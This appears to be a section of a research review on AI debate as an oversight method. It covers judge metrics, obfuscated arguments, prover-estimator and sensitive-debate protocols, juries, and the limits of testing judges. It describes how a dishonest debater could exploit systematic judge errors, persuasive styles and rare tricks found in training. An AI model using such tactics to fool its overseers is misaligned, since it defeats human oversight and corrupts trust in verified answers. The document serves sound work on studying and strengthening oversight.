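Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges prone to agree, and accuracy can hide that when most answers are right. In their example, a judge who always agrees with a proposer who is right 60.8% of the time has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They attribute this behaviour to the Opus judge under consultancy, but that judge's macro-F1 in their results was 0.615, so it can't have agreed every time. The example's figures are better read as an illustration.

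Michael worried that macro-F1 tends to be higher for judges who split their verdicts evenly, whether or not they know anything. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random has 0.40, although neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. (Michael gave the lower figure as 0.18, which is close to the F1 for wrong answers alone.) Debate could therefore raise macro-F1 just by making judges accept fewer answers, even if they learned nothing.

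The team acknowledged that this was a problem with their preprint and checked it in two ways. For the larger Qwen pair on code, they calculated the expected score of a judge who guesses at random but accepts answers as often as the real judge did. That score was 0.498 at debate's acceptance rate and 0.487 at consultancy's, a difference that explains about one point of a 14-point gap. They also recomputed the comparison with Youden's J, which is 0 for any judge who guesses at random, and debate's advantage was significant in all five successful cases.

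They then gave the gains in plain accuracy and in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones:

| Debater and task | Macro-F1 gain | Balanced accuracy gain | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 14.0 points | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Opus 4.6, ARC-AGI-2 | 15.7 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 14.0 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
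| Qwen3.5-122B, maths | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, maths | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

These gains are significant on all three scores, so the reply answers Michael's suspicion that the effect might be an artefact. But the size of the effect depends on the score. In the maths row for Qwen, the same verdicts give a gain of 15.5 points on one score and 2.5 on another. The team worked through the guessing check only for code.

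Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2, so it carries the same information as Youden's J. It also equals plain accuracy whenever half the answers are right, as in the experiments of Michael and most earlier researchers. Assigning sides at random and using Youden's J therefore both remove the same distortion. They still test judges on different things, because the wrong answers in an assigned experiment come from a model told to defend them, while those in an open experiment are the model's own mistakes.

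All of these scores depend on the answer key being right. In one BigCodeBench task, the instructions asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but the test required nine values. Both debaters wrote code that returned ten, the judge accepted it, and the benchmark counted the judge as wrong. Elasky and Nakasako found that debate judges accepted 90% of wrong solutions, a result that Elasky and colleagues now blame on faults like this. Their new study used other benchmarks, so it doesn't test that explanation.

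### When the critic has no reason to fight

Michael also objected that a critic free to agree is not a real opponent, while granting that open consultancy may be the more realistic baseline. A real opponent matters because the arguments for honesty in debate depend on each side gaining from exposing the other. A critic that simply reports its opinion helps only if that opinion is honest.

In their reply under *When does debate help a weak judge*, the team proposed a reward rule for training with such a critic. When the critic disagrees with the proposer, one side gains and the other loses, as in ordinary debate. When the two agree, both get nothing if they are right and lose if they are wrong. The penalty is meant to stop them from settling on a shared mistake. But as described, the rule gives the proposer no reward for a right answer that the critic confirms, so the proposer would be rewarded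 only when the critic disagreed and lost. The team plans to train models with both this rule and the zero-sum one, which would show whether the opposition matters.

Some evidence suggests that weak judges do better when the models oppose each other less. Jiang and colleagues had two models work through their disagreement step by step and compared this with adversarial debate. The collaborative version was 6.3 points better on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with stronger ones. They think a weak judge finds it easier to check a consensus than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. However, they compared judges using only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and neither had been trained with rewards for misleading the judge. If two models were both trying to get the judge to accept a falsehood, their consensus would be just as easy to follow.

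## Whether a dishonest debater can win by exploiting the judge

The argument that incentives matter more than accuracy fails if a debater can learn where the judge goes wrong. Suppose two judges, Grace and Heidi, each give the wrong verdict 30% of the time. Grace's mistakes are random, so she has a 70% chance of siding with the honest debater on any question. Heidi is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the other 30%.

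| | Grace | Heidi |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Honest debater's win rate on 70% of the questions | 70% | 100% |
| Honest debater's win rate on the other 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five verdicts | 84% | 70% |
| Share of questions on which lying pays | 0% | 30% |

Heidi's errors are systematic, and only her errors reward lying. Asking Grace five times and taking the majority verdict corrects many of her mistakes, but Heidi makes the same mistakes each time.

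Real judges probably fall somewhere between the two. In five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, 67% to 100% of the judge's errors after a debate consisted of accepting a wrong answer. Such lopsided errors don't look random, and a proposer could learn to exploit them.

A judge's mistakes can also depend on how a debater argues. If a judge trusts long speeches, a dishonest debater can exploit that on any question.

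### Changing the style and keeping the facts

Liu and colleagues tested whether style alone could change human verdicts in their detective-story debates, where one speaker accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known bias in human judgement, such as the tendency to mistake length or technical vocabulary for quality. They left the other side's speeches alone and told both sides not to invent facts. They did this for speakers accusing the culprit and for speakers accusing the innocent suspect, to separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

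Across 369 participants, verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Whether this shift makes lying the better strategy depends on how often the honest debater would otherwise win. An honest debater who would normally win 65% of the time would still win about 56% against a liar using these styles, but one who would normally win 55% would drop to about 46%, so lying would become the better strategy.

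The study used four styles, with estimated effects ranging from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, so the evidence supports an effect of the styles in general but doesn't show that any particular one works.

Liu and colleagues also selected rewritten debates that were likely to show an effect. Six language models judged each rewrite before any person read it, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure how well selected manipulations work, and probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Training also selects for whatever sways the judge, though, and it can try far more variations. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which style to use and didn't test whether training would produce it. In Kenton and colleagues'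 training runs, however, critics learned to sway a model judge without such instructions.

In self-play, both debaters are copies of one model and would learn the same tricks, but Liu and colleagues never had both sides use them at once. If a trick helps the honest debater and the liar equally, it may distract the judge without increasing the incentive to lie. A false belief that the judge already holds is more dangerous because it helps only the debater arguing for it.

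In the same study, judges were right 63% of the time when the speaker accusing the culprit went first, and 41% when that speaker went second. The gap is hard to interpret because that speaker always went first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two. It could come from speaking order, which would be alarming, or from the stories, whose difficulty varied a great deal.

The 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to suspect a speaker they have already decided against.

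### A flaw that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can win even when the judge ignores style completely. Suppose Alice claims that a very long number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob runs a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice splits her claim into a thousand smaller ones by dividing the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. To find it, Bob would have to find a factor, and the number is too long for either debater to do that.

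Debates that split a claim this way and continue on one part of it are called recursive. If Bob has to pick one range to dispute, he will pick a true claim 999 times out of 1,000. He could tell the judge there must be a mistake somewhere, but a liar could say the same about a correct argument with 1,000 steps. If the judge accepts every argument that Bob can't refute, the debate will reward false arguments like Alice's, and if the judge rejects them all, it will punish true ones.

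In the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano ran into in 2020, a dishonest debater makes a flawed argument, but neither debater knows where the flaw is. Cross-examination, their remedy for ambiguous language, doesn't help, because a copy of the dishonest debater can't locate the flaw either. They had no solution and suspected that the problem also limits other methods that break hard questions into easier ones. Buhl and colleagues make a solution one of the conditions of their safety case, along with good human input.

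### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, avoids the problem by giving up recursion. Alice must write out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be false, and Bob can find it by checking them in order. If every step is true, Alice wins whichever one Bob picks.

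This keeps the honest debater's computation manageable, as long as the debaters can work out how a person would judge any given step.

The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out her whole argument before Bob says anything. If the argument has a million steps, she has to produce all of them, whereas a recursive debate that halves the argument each round reaches a single step after about 20 rounds. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that for a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The method therefore covers a narrower class of problems than recursive debate was meant to reach.

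### Making the liar find the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Guan and Hou's small models barely learned to play, is still recursive but changes who has to find the flaw. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each part of the claim. The prover, Alice, then has to pick a part and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

In the example of the long number, Bob can give each of the thousand ranges a 99.9% chance of being free of factors. Together, those estimates correctly allow for one false claim among the thousand. Alice is now at a disadvantage because she doesn't know which range contains the factor, and to win she would have to find a range where 99.9% is clearly wrong.

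Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this game, an honest prover who has a suitable way of splitting a true claim can always win. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

The main restriction is that the split must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't have a large effect on whether the whole claim is true. The thousand ranges fail this test because a false claim about a single range overturns the conclusion. Alice would lose with that argument even if her number were prime, so she would have to find another. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because an honest estimator still beats false claims that rest on unstable arguments.

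The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions, so the liar may still win on some. The proof constructs Bob's winning strategy only after Alice's is fixed, so his strategy depends on hers. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each part given the others. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each part on its own.

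*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor protocol that addresses the first two of these weaknesses. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, or he can pick one part to dispute.

They give the example of a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers published on a subject support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Checking one of the 66 at random would expose her at least a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, because a single error would overturn the majority.

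If the papers need splitting up, Bob's chance of finding a lie falls by a factor of four at each level. With three levels, his chance is 1 in 64, so about 300 runs of the debate would give a 99% chance of exposing Alice. Covering every branch would take nearly a million checks.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. The protocol works for the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers.

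### Errors the proofs leave out

All of these proofs treat the human's answers to small questions as the standard of truth. They solve the problem of a judge who can't follow a long argument, but not the problem of a judge who is wrong about the small claim at the end of it.

Recursive debate can make this worse because the debaters choose where the debate ends. Suppose a judge is right about 99.9% of the million small claims that a debate might reach. The judge would look nearly perfect on a random sample of these claims, but a dishonest debater could try to steer the debate toward one of the thousand that the judge gets wrong.

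Stability offers some protection. In the example of the 99 papers, at least 17 of Alice's claims are false if she is lying, so one mistaken belief by the judge wouldn't be enough for her to win. But a judge who trusts everything in a prestigious journal could be wrong about all 17 if Alice chose them from that journal. This combines the two problems, since the argument is stable and the judge's errors are systematic.

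According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also consider it crucial to measure how judges do on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, as well as on average.

*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error as an open research problem. One remedy it proposes for study is weighting people's judgements by their confidence. This may help, since the more confident judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right more often. The agenda also calls for trials of prover-estimator debate with human participants.

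### Whether a jury helps

A jury helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of K judges errs at rate ε, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. According to *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models at judging whether answers were right, the variance of the share of wrong votes is:

ε(1 − ε) × (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Seven judges with independent errors cut this variance by 86% compared with one judge. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 17%.

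Language models seem closer to the second case. The best of ten three-model juries in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three stronger language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of 83 questions that Jev, a cheaper kind of automated judge, had confidently got wrong. The answer key may be wrong on some of these, since all four judges disagreed with it. Neither study tested juries on debates between dishonest advocates, but models that share mistakes on ordinary grading would probably share them there too.

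Carro and colleagues tested panels of three people who judged debates by majority vote, and the panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Most of that gain comes from the debate rather than the voting, because individual judges from largely the same sample were right 61.3% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, three-person votes would have been right about 67% of the time. The experiment had only 72 groups, too few to determine whether the shortfall came from correlated errors or chance.

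Panels rarely helped model judges. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them prompted to hold a false belief about the topic. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time, so discussion favoured the false view.

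Mixed panels did better, with discussion raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges came from different models and had different personas. This fits the argument for diverse juries, but the experiment changed the models and personas together, so either could explain the gain. Carro and colleagues did not test the most direct use of the idea, simple voting by mixed panels.

All the debaters in these experiments argued for fixed answers and had no training against the jury. A trained debater would look for arguments that convince most of the jurors, and a jury helps only if those arguments are harder to find than ones that fool a single judge.

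### Learning from a fallible judge

Lechner and colleagues show that training can settle on a wrong answer even when the judge follows its own rules perfectly. In one example, the debaters repeatedly face the same yes-or-no question. The proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments. One argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the responder says. If the proposer uses the other, the judge adopts whichever answer the responder's reply favours.

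The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the responder's reply happens to favour that answer, the judge confirms it. Because this wins, the proposer repeats the same move, and the debate settles permanently on the wrong answer.

A badly chosen training goal would not stop the responder from doing this. If the goal is to minimise worst-case losses, every strategy scores the same, because a proposer with the decisive argument would win every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the rounds the responder could have won. The responder then has a reason to attack, and the expected number of wrong answers drops from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

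Their finding that a few wrong verdicts can cause many wrong answers applies to debaters who cooperate to learn the truth. Even so, if the debaters would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, and the judge errs *k* times, a suitable strategy limits the expected number of mistakes to 16 × *d* × *k*. Wrong verdicts could still cause many mistakes when *d* is large, and the errors that a dishonest debater seeks out are likely to be closer to the worst case than random ones.

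### Whether a test before training could show the problem

Average accuracy can't show in advance whether a judge can be exploited, since Grace and Heidi both score 70%. Repeating each debate many times would distinguish them on questions with known answers, because Heidi would get the same ones wrong every time. But this would only test how the judges respond to the arguments that current debaters make.

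Measuring judge accuracy is unlikely to detect a trick that is rare before training. Suppose a dishonest debater writes a speech that reliably fools the judge in one draft out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 debates with one draft each has about a 10% chance of including such a speech. If the debater wrote 50 drafts for each debate and submitted the most persuasive, the trick would appear in about five debates and lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A training run that generated a million drafts would produce the trick about 100 times, and rewarding it each time would make it common.

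Tests in which agents optimise against the judge, such as Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N sampling, are more informative. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* builds on the 2018 digit experiment by varying how strongly the agents do this. With a fixed judge, accuracy under consultancy fell as the agents became more capable, while accuracy under debate stayed flat. But debate barely beat averaging the judge's guesses over random parts of the image, so the opponent seemed mainly to limit reward hacking. When the judge was trained too, debate was about as effective as consultancy.

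The most useful measure would be the judge's accuracy against the best lie anyone can find. Barnes and colleagues searched for such lies by hand, and Irving and colleagues could try every false digit in their small game. Low accuracy would be strong evidence that the judge can be exploited. High accuracy would mean only that the search had failed, since a trained debater might find a lie the testers missed.

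Developers could repeat the search during training on questions with known answers, but many of the tasks they want to use debate for have no known answers. On those tasks, a successful trick would look the same as progress, because the debater would win more often and the judge would report no problem.
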